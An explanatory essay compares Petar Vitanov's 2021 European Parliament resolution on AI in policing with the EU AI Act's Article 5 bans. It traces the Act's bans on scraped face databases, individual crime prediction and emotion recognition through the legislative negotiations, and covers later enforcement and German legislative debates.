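# How far Petar Vitanov's 2021 report on AI in policing carried into the EU AI Act's prohibitions

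## The 2021 report and its route into the AI Act

Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, was a member of the European Parliament (MEP) from 2019 to 2024. He wrote a report for its civil liberties committee on how police forces and criminal courts use artificial intelligence. The full Parliament adopted the report on 6 October 2021 as the resolution *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). In it, MEPs asked for bans or halts on several practices, including facial recognition by police and software that predicts who will commit a crime. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, its binding law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 of the Act prohibits a short list of practices, and several of these prohibitions resemble what Vitanov had asked for.

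Comparing the two texts can show how closely they resemble each other. It is harder to tell whether the report caused the resemblance, because data protection authorities and campaigners were asking for much the same things in the same months.

### A resolution that binds nobody

Vitanov's text was an own-initiative report, which a parliamentary committee writes on a subject of its choosing rather than in response to a draft law. Under the EU treaties, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has an almost exclusive right to draft laws, which Parliament and the Council of member state governments then amend and vote on. Once the plenary adopts an own-initiative report, it becomes Parliament's stated opinion but has no legal force. Parliament can also formally request a legislative proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines, but Vitanov's report was not such a request.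 In the last of the report's 36 paragraphs, Parliament only instructs its President to forward the text to the Council and the Commission.

The committee approved the report on 29 June 2021 by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions (Paulic, *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*). In the plenary, the main opposition came from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group. Some of its members tabled amendments to delete the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance, but the plenary rejected the amendments on 5 October (Mangin, *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*). The final vote was 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. All but seven EPP members voted against, while the Socialists, the liberal Renew group and the Greens voted unanimously in favour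 (Rogal, 2021, *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*).

The main demands, with their paragraph numbers, were:

- a moratorium on facial recognition by police for identification, except to identify victims of crime (27)
- a permanent ban on automated recognition of gait, voice and other bodily signals in public places (26)
- a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places (31)
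- a ban on police use of private face databases such as Clearview AI's (28)
- no police use of AI to predict who is likely to commit a crime (24)
- a ban on AI that proposes judicial decisions (16)
- a ban on mass scoring of individuals (32)
- compulsory fundamental rights impact assessments before police or courts deploy any AI system (20)
- regular independent audits, with the results in public registers (21)

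MEPs did not ask for a general ban on emotion recognition, though they said its scientific validity was contested and objected to a lie-detection trial at EU borders.

### The debate of 4 October 2021

Vitanov opened the plenary debate by calling AI a method and a tool that must serve people's well-being, and by asking for "clear red lines", according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021). He spent much of his speech on errors, saying that faulty tools had cost people their social security benefits, that flawed facial recognition had led to arrests, and that the victims were always the poor, immigrants, people of colour or Eastern Europeans. He cited data from NGOs, the committee's 2020 visit to Washington, and what the American Civil Liberties Union had told the US Congress in 2019 about higher error rates for people of colour.

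Vitanov's other objections would apply even if the software were accurate. If cameras can recognise everyone in a crowd, people lose the anonymity of the group and may stay away from demonstrations. In Vitanov's view, the very purpose of a system that profiles people as criminals before they have done anything also conflicts with the presumption of innocence. The resolution contains both permanent bans, which objections of principle like these support, and halts until the technology improves, which objections about accuracy support. This is one reason it is hard to judge how closely the later law follows the resolution.

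Ylva Johansson, the Commissioner for Home Affairs, replied by citing police cases. Gunmen had shot the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries that summer, and police caught the suspects within the hour using camera systems and a fragment of a number plate. In one German state, police had seized 3,000 terabytes of data in child abuse investigations in a single year, and one officer would have needed more than 2,000 years to review it. She agreed that there was no room for mass surveillance, said that experts must confirm every potential match before police act on it, and denied that Europe had to choose between security and rights.

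These examples mostly fell outside what the report proposed to restrict. MEPs had not proposed to ban number-plate readers or software that sorts seized images, and their moratorium on facial recognition exempted its use to identify victims. Johansson made a stronger argument when she pointed out that the Commission's draft law already banned mass social scoring and, with a few exceptions, live biometric identification in public.

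The EPP's speakers wanted conditions instead of the bans Vitanov proposed. Tom Vandenkendelaere proposed judging each use in context, by its necessity, proportionality, limits in time and place and, where needed, prior legal authorisation. Tomislav Sokol would have allowed facial recognition in public to find a missing child, stop a specific and imminent terrorist threat, or trace suspects of serious crime, exceptions close to those in the Commission's draft. Eugen Jurzyca, from the conservative ECR group, asked for honest comparisons of human and algorithmic decisions and cited New Jersey's reform of pre-trial detention as a success for algorithms. His colleague Angel Dzhambazki, who had written the legal affairs committee's opinion on the report, ridiculed the paragraph on misidentified minorities and asked whether anyone thought AI was a racist.

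Vitanov ended by inviting supporters of conditional use to explain themselves to a single mother in a poor neighbourhood whose children the software had marked as potential criminals.

### What the order of events allows

The Commission published its draft AI Act, which sorted uses of AI by risk, in April 2021, before either vote on Vitanov's report. *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), a Commission official's slide presentation to a Council working party that September, explains the scheme. Article 5 covers the top category, practices that the EU prohibits as unacceptable. Systems in the high-risk category below it are legal if they meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight and pass a conformity assessment before they reach the market. The choice between these categories therefore determines whether police may use a tool under supervision or not at all.

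The draft Article 5 listed four prohibited practices: harmful subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places. Gross called the list "deliberately narrow". The Commission had classed police tools for individual risk assessment and emotion detection as high-risk.

| Date | Step | Effect on the list of bans |
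|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission publishes its draft | Four bans, including social scoring and live identification by police (with three exceptions) |
| October 2021 | Parliament adopts Vitanov's report | None |
| April 2022 | Parliament's two lead negotiators present a draft report | Adds individual crime prediction |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position | Adds scraping of face images and emotion recognition, among others |
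| December 2023 | Parliament, Council and Commission reach a deal | Keeps the scraping ban, narrows the bans on crime prediction and emotion recognition |
| March 2024 | Parliament's final vote | None |
| February 2025 | The bans start to apply | None |

The Commission's draft law of April 2021 already included a ban on social scoring and the basic restriction on live identification, so Parliament's resolution that October cannot have caused either. The Commission may have known of MEPs' concerns earlier, since Vitanov's committee held a public hearing on the subject in February 2020. But in the resolution's paragraph on scoring, MEPs credited the idea of a ban to the Commission's own High-Level Expert Group on AI, which was also a source for the draft law on that point.

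The timing does allow the 2021 report to have influenced the bans on crime prediction, scraping and emotion recognition. All three came from Parliament's amendments, though at different times. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led Parliament's work on the Act as rapporteurs and wrote the draft report of April 2022 (European Parliament, 2022). They added one practice to the prohibited list, "predictive policing", because it breached the presumption of innocence. Vitanov and Benifei had both made that argument in a debate in October 2021, where Benifei spoke for the Socialists. The rapporteurs also wrote that the draft contained the points on which they "could easily agree", which suggests that they agreed on this ban from the start.

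But they left police detection of a person's emotional state in the high-risk category and did not name scraping among their additions. Those two bans therefore entered Parliament's text more than six months after the resolution, between April 2022 and the vote of June 2023. This delay makes it more likely that other causes contributed.

The formal references do not lead back to Vitanov's report either. In the committee report of May 2023 (European Parliament, 2023), MEPs added an opinion of the European Central Bank and the joint opinion of the EU's data protection authorities to the citations at the head of the law. The plenary kept both additions in the position it adopted in June (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). The 2021 resolution is not among these citations. Recital 5 refers to Parliament's October 2020 resolution on the ethics of AI. That resolution was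 a formal request for legislation, and the Commission had already cited it in its own draft. The lack of a citation to the 2021 resolution is only weak evidence against influence, since MEPs could follow their own earlier opinion without citing it.

### People and rival sources

Vitanov is the direct link between the two texts. Parltrack's *18 Shadow reports of Petar VITANOV*, a listing on a site that tracks Parliament's work, includes the AI Act. A shadow rapporteur negotiates a file for a political group, alongside the rapporteur. Vitanov did this for the Socialists in the civil liberties committee, while his group colleague Benifei was rapporteur for the internal market committee. He was therefore part of the negotiations in which MEPs settled their position on police use of AI. The listing does not show which amendments he wrote or got adopted.

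Others also worked on both files. Benifei and Tudorache had both spoken in the 2021 debate, where Benifei demanded that the exceptions in the draft Article 5 be removed. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate, wrote a committee opinion on Vitanov's report and later another on the AI Act. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, told the chamber that the vote was a signal for the coming law. Maite Pagazaurtundúa, of the same group, expected the report to mark Parliament's political position, although she had doubts about the moratorium on facial recognition. Their remarks make it plausible that the October 2021 vote had a modest effect by showing the negotiators that stricter bans had a majority even without the EPP.

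Others had made the same demands, some of them earlier. In June 2021 a joint opinion by the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which MEPs later cited, called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in public places, including faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and other biometric or behavioural signals. Paragraph 26 of the resolution has nearly the same list, without faces. The opinion also called for a ban on most emotion recognition, which went further than Vitanov's report. Benifei cited the Supervisor in the October debate. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of civil society groups, had been campaigning for a ban on biometric mass surveillance since 2020. If an MEP proposed such a ban in 2022, any of these could have been the source, and the wording alone will rarely show which one.

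Parliament's bans are harder to trace after June 2023, because the three institutions settle the final text of a law in closed negotiations known as trilogues. The German news site netzpolitik.org published one document from that stage, the Council's trilogue text of December 2023, which can be compared with Parliament's position and the adopted Article 5.

### Courts, scoring, assessments and registers

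Four of the report's demands lie outside the disputes over faces, emotions and crime prediction, and they fared unevenly.

The AI Act does not include the ban MEPs sought on AI that proposes judicial decisions. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Courts may therefore use them, on the understanding that a human makes the final decision.

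Article 5 covers mass scoring, as it did in the Commission's draft. The final ban is broader than the draft's in that it also covers private companies, not only public authorities. A score is still illegal only if it leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and some private firms to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. Vitanov's report had called for such assessments for every AI system in policing and justice, with civil society taking part and the results made public as far as possible. The requirement has not yet taken effect. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations for uses such as policing by 16 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an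 independent information site about the Act. The same law lets authorities reuse parts of their data protection assessments.

The public register that the report proposed exists as an EU database of high-risk systems, but police, migration and border authorities register theirs in a section that the public cannot see. That exception defeats most of the register's purpose for policing, the report's subject. The Act also does not impose a general duty to carry out the regular independent audits whose results were to fill the register.

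The July 2026 law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Neither ban derives from Vitanov's report. The legislators justified them by the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act's adoption, and Irish Legal News, in *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*, credited the Irish MEP Michael McNamara, Parliament's rapporteur on the amending law. The 2021 resolution mentions child abuse only as a crime that AI might help police to fight. The amendments to Article 5, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital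 Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, only insert new points and paragraphs, so the eight older bans remain as Parliament and the Council adopted them in 2024.

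## The ban on building face databases from scraped images

In paragraph 28 of the 2021 resolution, MEPs singled out Clearview AI, an American company that sells police forces a search engine for faces. They said it had illegally collected more than three billion pictures from social networks and other websites, including pictures of EU citizens. MEPs asked member states to make police disclose whether they used Clearview or an equivalent, and called for a ban on the use of private facial recognition databases in law enforcement. The ban they wanted had no end date and no exception for identifying victims, unlike their moratorium on police facial recognition.

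Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act is aimed at the same kind of company, but it prohibits anyone from using AI to build a face database out of scraped images. It leaves searches of such databases to other rules, whereas Vitanov's report would have stopped police from searching private face databases, whoever had built them.

### How a face search service works

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a non-binding interpretation of Article 5 from February 2025, include an example that closely resembles Clearview. In the example, a program called a scraper searches social media sites for images of human faces and copies them, along with the web address and sometimes the location and the person's name. Software then measures the features of each face and turns them into a series of numbers, usually called a template. The company indexes these templates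 so that a computer can compare them quickly.

When a police officer uploads a photo of an unknown suspect, the software makes a template of that face too and looks for similar templates in its database. The web addresses stored with any similar pictures may lead the officer to a name. The company therefore has to collect and measure everybody's face before it can identify a suspect, and most people in its database have no connection to any investigation.

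### What the article prohibits

Article 5, as reproduced in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, bans AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. Companies may not put such systems on the EU market, and nobody may use them. The ban applies only if all of its elements are present, and the Commission has interpreted each one.

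Under the ban, any collection of data organised for quick searching by computer counts as a database. The collection can be temporary or spread over several places, and facial recognition need not be its only purpose. Scraping is the automatic extraction of data by crawlers, bots and similar tools. It is untargeted if it takes in as much as possible without looking for particular people. Respecting robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should leave alone, does not make scraping targeted. People who post their own photos on social media do not consent by doing so to being included in a face database.

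The ban does not cover targeted collection, such as gathering pictures of one wanted criminal or of a defined group, like the victims whom human traffickers advertise online. A company could try to exploit this by scraping pictures of one group after another, but the European Commission treats that as untargeted if the company ends up with much the same database as untargeted scraping would have produced.

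The Commission also considers that the article does not apply if the scraping involves no AI. This could help a company that downloads images with a simple crawler and only afterwards uses AI to turn the faces into templates. A regulator could reply that the AI software is still creating the facial recognition database. The ban does not cover voice samples, or collections of faces used to train AI models that identify nobody, including image generators that produce fictional people. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that copyright and data protection law may still apply to such training data.

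### Broader and narrower than the report

The Act applies to more people and organisations than paragraph 28 does. A company may not indiscriminately scrape faces for a database, whether it works for the police, shops, employers or private individuals, and a police force may not do so for a database of its own. The article has no exception for law enforcement, unlike the rules on live facial recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks legislators deliberately left one out so that nobody could use policing as a pretext to get around the ban.

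The ban is narrower than what Vitanov's report called for, because a private database can be legal. If a company built one from photos that people had knowingly supplied for that purpose, Article 5(1)(e) would not apply, but Vitanov's report would still have barred the police from using it. Legislators also left the disclosure that MEPs wanted out of Article 5, and the EU register does not replace it because the police section is hidden.

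### A police search in an older database

Article 5(1)(e) probably does not prohibit a police officer in an EU country from searching for a suspect's photo in a database that an American company compiled before 2025 and has not added to since. The officer's software neither creates nor expands the database, and the European Commission considers databases from before February 2025 that are no longer growing through AI scraping a matter for data protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible legal gap here.

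The case is harder if the company keeps scraping, as a commercial service has good reason to do. The company may well be in breach, because it is expanding its database and the AI Act also applies to foreign providers that sell their systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there. Whether the officer is also in breach could depend on whether the scraper and the search tool count as one AI system. If they do, the officer is using a system that expands a face database; if not, the officer is using only the search tool. The Commission's guidelines do not settle this, and the Future of Privacy Forum leaves open whether European police may use a database that someone built outside the EU.

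Data protection law is clearer on this. Police forces are subject to the Law Enforcement Directive, the policing counterpart of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 10 of the directive, they may process biometric data to identify people only where this is strictly necessary, subject to safeguards, and authorised by EU or national law. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that untargeted scraping can meet these conditions. The Commission sees no legal basis in any EU data protection law for scraping faces indiscriminately or for using the resulting databases. In paragraph 28, MEPs had already quoted the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, as finding that police use of Clearview would "likely not be consistent with the EU data protection regime".

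The officer's search is therefore probably illegal, but under data protection law, which makes the prohibition less firm than the one MEPs asked for. The directive requires an assessment of necessity and proportionality, and a national parliament can try to satisfy this requirement by passing a law that authorises such searches. The directive also relies heavily on complaints made after a search. In Austria, police compared a photo from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and began investigating an innocent person. The data protection authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, an account by epicenter.works, the digital rights group that filed the complaint.

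### Why governments accepted the ban

Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* made public the Council's trilogue text, which contains this ban in almost its final form. In that version, the ban ended with the words "in line with EU data protection law" in square brackets, which a scraping company might have read as permission to continue if it complied with that law. The final text omits them. Legislators also added the phrase "for this specific purpose" to the ban on putting such systems into service. The Commission reads this phrase as exempting general scraping tools that somebody could also use to fill a face database. Neither change affects a service like Clearview's.

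One likely reason for the lack of resistance is that authorities had already found the practice illegal. Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview €20 million in February 2022, prohibited further collection and ordered it to erase its data on people in Italy. The French authority fined it the same amount that October. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European authorities that investigated Clearview collectively found that it had no lawful basis for processing the data and failed to respect people's rights to see and delete it. Governments would have had trouble defending such a database as a legitimate police tool.

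The ban also took little away from national police forces, which kept their own databases of suspects and could still collect images of particular people. By contrast, García Majado's *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* links the weakening of the crime prediction ban to the interests of member states that already used such software. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains that the scraping ban rests on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, while the bans specific to law enforcement rest on its power over data protection. Governments could therefore treat the scraping ban as a rule about products, although there is no direct evidence that this swayed them.

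The fines also affect how much credit Vitanov's report deserves. The French decision came between April 2022 and June 2023, the same period in which the scraping ban entered Parliament's text. Privacy groups had already challenged Clearview in May 2021, as Euronews' *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview* (2021) reported. Paragraph 28 may have helped to put the company on Parliament's agenda, but it is a less likely source for the ban's wording, since it was about the police as customers and Article 5(1)(e) is about those who do the scraping.

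### Clearview after the fines

The Dutch authority fined Clearview another €30 million in September 2024, five months before the AI Act's ban took effect. The company's most prominent dispute since then has been in the United Kingdom, where the AI Act does not apply but data protection law still largely follows the GDPR. The Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing on a £7.5 million fine for 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's arguments that its technology does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. Monitoring the behaviour of people in the country is one of the grounds on which UK data protection law can apply to a company based abroad. The campaign group Privacy International replied that working for foreign police forces does not exempt a company from that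 law (see Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

All these cases rest on data protection law, not on Article 5(1)(e). In *60 miliard tváří*, the Czech journalist Vlačihová regards Clearview as a test of whether Europe can enforce the GDPR, and thinks the test is going badly. Her article also covers PimEyes, a face search engine open to the public. The title refers to 60 billion faces, twenty times the number of pictures that alarmed MEPs in 2021. The AI Act gives regulators a second prohibition to invoke, but they still have to enforce it against companies outside the EU.

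### Germany's plan for police face searches online

The German government wants its police to search the open internet by face. The idea gained support in 2024, after journalists used a face search to find Daniela Klette, an alleged member of the left-wing terrorist group Red Army Faction. Friedo de Vries, head of Lower Saxony's state criminal police, wanted the same ability for offences that carry more than a year in prison but acknowledged that it had no legal basis, according to Biometric Update's *Police set facial recognition on collision course with AI Act in Germany*. A detectives' federation argued that police should be able to use the same tool as investigative journalists. The American digital rights group EFF objected that an early draft law violated the AI Act's ban on face databases.

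In April 2026 the cabinet approved a new attempt, which would let the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Federal Police and the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees run automated face searches, according to Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition*. Officers currently have to look through social networks by hand. Under the bills, they could upload a photo and have software find other pictures of the same person (The Record's *German officials advance legislation that would expand law enforcement use*). A separate Justice Ministry bill would change the code of criminal procedure to let investigators search for witnesses as well as suspects, as heise's *Digital dragnet* noted. The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, presented these powers as modern investigative tools.

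The bills' supporters can draw a legal argument from the European Commission's guidelines. The Commission classes software that searches the internet for the face in a given picture as targeted scraping, and doubts that the matches would form a "database". On that reading, Article 5(1)(e) does not cover a search for one suspect.

The search engine researcher Dirk Lewandowski argues in Biometric Update's *Germany considers allowing face biometric web searches by police* that there is no workable way to compare a face with images across the whole internet on demand, so someone has to build a database of templates first. Even a search for one person would then rely on a database containing millions of others. Two other passages of the guidelines support him, since the Commission counts temporary databases as databases and says that the untargeted part of a mixed system remains illegal. Police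 could avoid the problem by checking only a short list of profiles, such as those of a suspect's friends. That would be of little use when they have only a photo and don't know who is in it, which is the situation the bills are meant for.

An agency could instead buy access to an existing database. More than a dozen civil society groups, among them the hacker association Chaos Computer Club, fear that agencies will sign contracts with Clearview or PimEyes. Paragraph 28 would have ruled out such contracts. Under the AI Act, their legality would depend on how the unsettled questions about older and foreign databases are resolved, and otherwise on data protection law.

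The internet industry has objected too. Klaus Landefeld, a board member of the industry association eco, said in Biometric Update's *Germany moves to allow police facial recognition searches of online images* that "the Internet is not a biometric search archive". Baack's *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (2026) reported that opponents had gathered more than 167,000 signatures by the first debate in the Bundestag, the German parliament, in July 2026. The parliament's interior committee heard experts on 21 September. Köver's *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (2026) reported that experts considered the bills unconstitutional, but the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) described opinions ranging from approval, in some cases with requests for changes, to complete rejection.

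## The partial bans on crime prediction and emotion recognition

Governments accepted Parliament's ban on scraping faces almost word for word but resisted its bans on crime prediction and emotion recognition. The AI Act omits mainly the parts of those two bans that would have restricted police and border guards.

### Why MEPs opposed crime prediction

Predictive policing software uses patterns in past crimes to estimate where crimes will happen next or who will commit them. In paragraph 24 of the 2021 resolution, the European Parliament accepted that such software can find correlations, but said that it cannot establish causes or reliably predict what an individual will do. Suppose most of a city's convicted burglars come from one district. This could be because more burglars live there, or because the police patrol it more heavily and so catch more of them. Software trained on police records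 cannot distinguish between these explanations, and if it sends more patrols to the district, next year's records will seem to confirm the prediction. MEPs described this problem in paragraph 22, warning that the training data "reflects ongoing surveillance priorities".

They also noted that false alerts can far outnumber correct ones even when the error rate is small. Suppose 100 of a city's 100,000 adults will commit a serious assault next year, and the software flags 90 of them but also 2% of everyone else. The police have a list of 2,088 people, of whom 1,998 will not commit such an assault.

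MEPs also heard from police forces. On a visit to the United States in February 2020, members of the civil liberties committee were told by the police departments of New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, that both had phased out their predictive policing programmes because the programmes were ineffective, had a discriminatory impact and failed in practice. Both departments had turned to community policing instead, and MEPs wrote that crime had fallen as a result. MEPs gave no figures, and a fall in crime after the switch does not show that community policing caused it, which is much the same objection they had raised to the software a few lines earlier.

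In paragraph 24, MEPs concluded that a prediction "cannot constitute the sole basis for an intervention", which would let the police use predictions alongside other evidence. But they ended the paragraph with a stronger position, opposing any police use of AI to pick out likely offenders, whether individuals or groups, from past behaviour, group membership, location or similar characteristics. That objection would apply even if the police had other evidence. It is less clear whether MEPs also opposed maps of burglary hotspots, which rate streets rather than people.

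### What "solely" means in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that estimate how likely someone is to commit a crime, if the estimate rests solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone. The characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts and type of car. The ban does not apply to software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". Police may use such software, which the Act classes as high-risk.

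The word "solely" recalls the weaker conclusion of paragraph 24, but MEPs were discussing how police use a prediction, while the Act's wording refers to the information used to make it. The Act is therefore stricter in one respect, because police may not calculate a score from a profile alone, even if nobody acts on it. Once there is real evidence against a person, however, police may make the kind of prediction that MEPs opposed outright.

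A police force might enter a 24-year-old man's age, nationality and address into a program that predicts crime. He has a foreign passport and lives in a district with many burglaries, but nothing connects him to any crime. The program rates him as likely to commit a burglary within a year. The European Commission gives a very similar example about terrorism in its guidelines and assumes that such a system is illegal.

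A month later, detectives investigating a series of break-ins find that a camera recorded his car near three of the houses on the nights of the break-ins, and that he has sold a stolen laptop online. They run the program again with this evidence added, to help decide whether to watch him in case he plans another burglary. The ban no longer applies, because the detectives already suspect him based on facts that others can check.

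His age, nationality and address may still raise his score, and Article 5(1)(d) does not limit how much weight they carry. The Commission says only that any additional elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that police cannot escape the ban by adding a trivial one. The Law Enforcement Directive separately prohibits profiling that discriminates on grounds such as ethnic origin, which might help the man if his nationality was used as a substitute for his ethnic origin.

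The law would be less clear if the police had no current evidence against him but knew of a ten-year-old burglary conviction. The conviction is a verifiable fact about a crime, but not about a crime he is now suspected of. The Commission accepts tools that use criminal history to help decide on early release from prison, but it does not discuss police forces that score people who are not in custody on their old convictions.

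### Who gave way on crime prediction

The European Parliament adopted a much wider ban in June 2023. The Council's trilogue text from December 2023, which Henning published, was narrower than the final law.

| | 2021 resolution | Parliament, June 2023 | Council, December 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice opposed or banned | Police use of AI to identify likely offenders | Assessing the risk of offending, or predicting offences, from profiles, traits or past crimes | Opening a criminal investigation solely because of an AI prediction | Assessing a person's risk of offending solely from a profile or traits |
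| Predictions about groups | Opposed | Banned | Allowed | Allowed unless applied to a person |
| Administrative offences | Not mentioned | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sale of the software | Not mentioned | Banned | Allowed | Banned |

The Council gave up its position that the ban should cover only the opening of an investigation, and it accepted a ban on selling the software. It also dropped a condition that prohibited such investigations only if there was neither a reasonable suspicion based on facts nor a meaningful human assessment of the prediction. Read literally, that condition would have allowed an investigation without any suspicion, as long as an officer carefully reviewed the prediction. Under the final law, the officer's own assessment has to rest on facts.

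Parliament gave up more. It lost its references to groups, location and past criminal behaviour, and it accepted the word "solely", which was not in its own version. The Council's text comes closest to the statement in Vitanov's report that a prediction cannot be the sole basis for an intervention, so the governments probably brought that limit into the law, rather than the MEPs who had voted for the 2021 resolution. The governments need not have taken it from the resolution, because EU data protection law already restricted decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

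Parliament's negotiators were also divided. According to press reports that Henning cites, Tudorache supported the Council's demands for a time, and so did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Socialist group. Her party was in government in Spain and wanted the talks to succeed. Benifei, from the same group, opposed the demands, and Parliament's side eventually responded with its own list, which again contained more bans.

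The Council's document gives the wording but no reasons for it. García Majado points to the states already using such tools, and also thinks legislators regarded Parliament's version as excessive. That version would have applied well beyond the police, because MEPs had expressly included systems that predict fraud and extended the ban to administrative offences.

The European Commission has since argued that prediction can make police forces with scarce resources more efficient and let them act before a crime happens. It leaves place-based tools out of the ban because they do not in principle assess an individual, and administrative offences because prosecuting them usually intrudes less on people's rights. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a reason to doubt that last argument, because it shows that a government can do a great deal of damage without prosecuting anyone. AlgorithmWatch's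 *As of February 2025* (2025) describes how a biased algorithm flagged innocent people as fraudsters, and many were ruined financially.

### How much the crime prediction ban catches

The European Commission states that Article 5(1)(d) does not ban crime prediction outright, but it expects the article to prohibit some systems. One of its examples is a police tool that rates children's risk of future violence partly from the ratings of their siblings, friends and parents. Officers then register the children and refer them to youth services. Another is a tax authority's program that searches all tax returns for likely criminals and relies on traits such as dual nationality. The ban would not apply if the authority were looking only for administrative irregularities.

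A program that predicts burglaries by neighbourhood is legal, and so are sensors that locate gunshots. The ban still applies if police use a neighbourhood's score to profile a resident, because the Commission treats that as a prediction about a person. This preserves a little of what MEPs wanted on location, but it does not help residents who object when a program's inferences from earlier arrests lead to heavier patrols in their street.

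Judges may also use risk assessments when they decide whether to hold a suspect before trial. The Commission's example is a tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases and on factors such as age group, income and employment status. The judge must have valid grounds for detention apart from the tool's result. But the tool still predicts a suspect's behaviour largely from what other people did, the method MEPs distrusted.

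Much depends on what the human reviewer does. García Majado asks whether one person is enough and what that person must do. She notes that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's result, could turn the review into a formality. The Future of Privacy Forum cites the Dutch data protection authority's view that human intervention must contribute to the decision and not be merely symbolic. Similarly, when software screens air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that staff must review each match individually, using objective criteria.

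In *Packed with Loopholes*, a joint analysis by Liberties, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the European Civic Forum, Day, Iwańska and colleagues (2024) predicted that the Act's prohibitions would probably become "empty declarations". They describe the crime prediction ban as applying only when the software is not supporting a police officer's assessment. This makes the exception sound wider than it is, because it does not cover an officer who has only a hunch and the software's score. AlgorithmWatch calls predictive policing "partially banned", which is closer to the Act's text.

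Article 5(1)(d) would probably not have stopped the Dutch probation service from using OxRec, an algorithm it ran about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether people would reoffend, because the European Commission accepts tools that help officers assess people already serving a sentence. A footnote to the Commission's guidelines cites OxRec as an example of the opportunities that such systems offer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and could lead to discrimination, and the justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. The Forum also reports that no authority had announced any action under Article 5 by early 2026, although authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025.

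### What MEPs said about emotion recognition

Emotion recognition software measures a person's face, voice or movements and infers what the person feels or intends. In paragraph 30 of the resolution, the European Parliament called the software's scientific validity contested "in a law enforcement context", citing cameras that track eye movements and changes in pupil size. MEPs did not ask for a ban in that paragraph.

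In paragraph 31, MEPs expressed strong concern about iBorderCtrl, a research project that the EU had funded under Horizon 2020. Travellers answered a computer's questions in front of a webcam before their trip, and AI analysed 38 "microgestures" for signs that they were lying. The project tested this in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. MEPs called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in public places and an end to EU funding of research likely to lead to it. These remedies did not fit the case, because a traveller questioned by webcam at home is not in a public place. Paragraph 26, on bodily signals in public places, could have covered emotion recognition in a railway station but not this interview.

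### How the ban moved to offices and schools

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere emotion recognition is high-risk but legal. The ban therefore covers settings that MEPs had not mentioned in 2021 when discussing emotion recognition, and leaves out policing and border control, where its use had worried them. The data protection authorities had called for such a ban in their joint opinion, which is a more plausible source than Vitanov's report.

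In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban that would have closed the gap. It prohibited emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education, with no exceptions. MEPs gave three scientific reasons: people do not reliably show a given emotion through the same movements, the same movement can accompany different emotions, and the way people express emotions varies with culture and context. They also considered the danger of abuse especially great in these four settings.

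The Council's text kept the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education, dropped it for policing and border control, and added the medical and safety exceptions. The final law follows that text almost exactly. The Council had wanted to prohibit only the use of the software, and Parliament's main gain was to extend the ban to selling it and putting it into service. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch told Henning that governments apparently wanted to promote some of the most foolish systems one could imagine.

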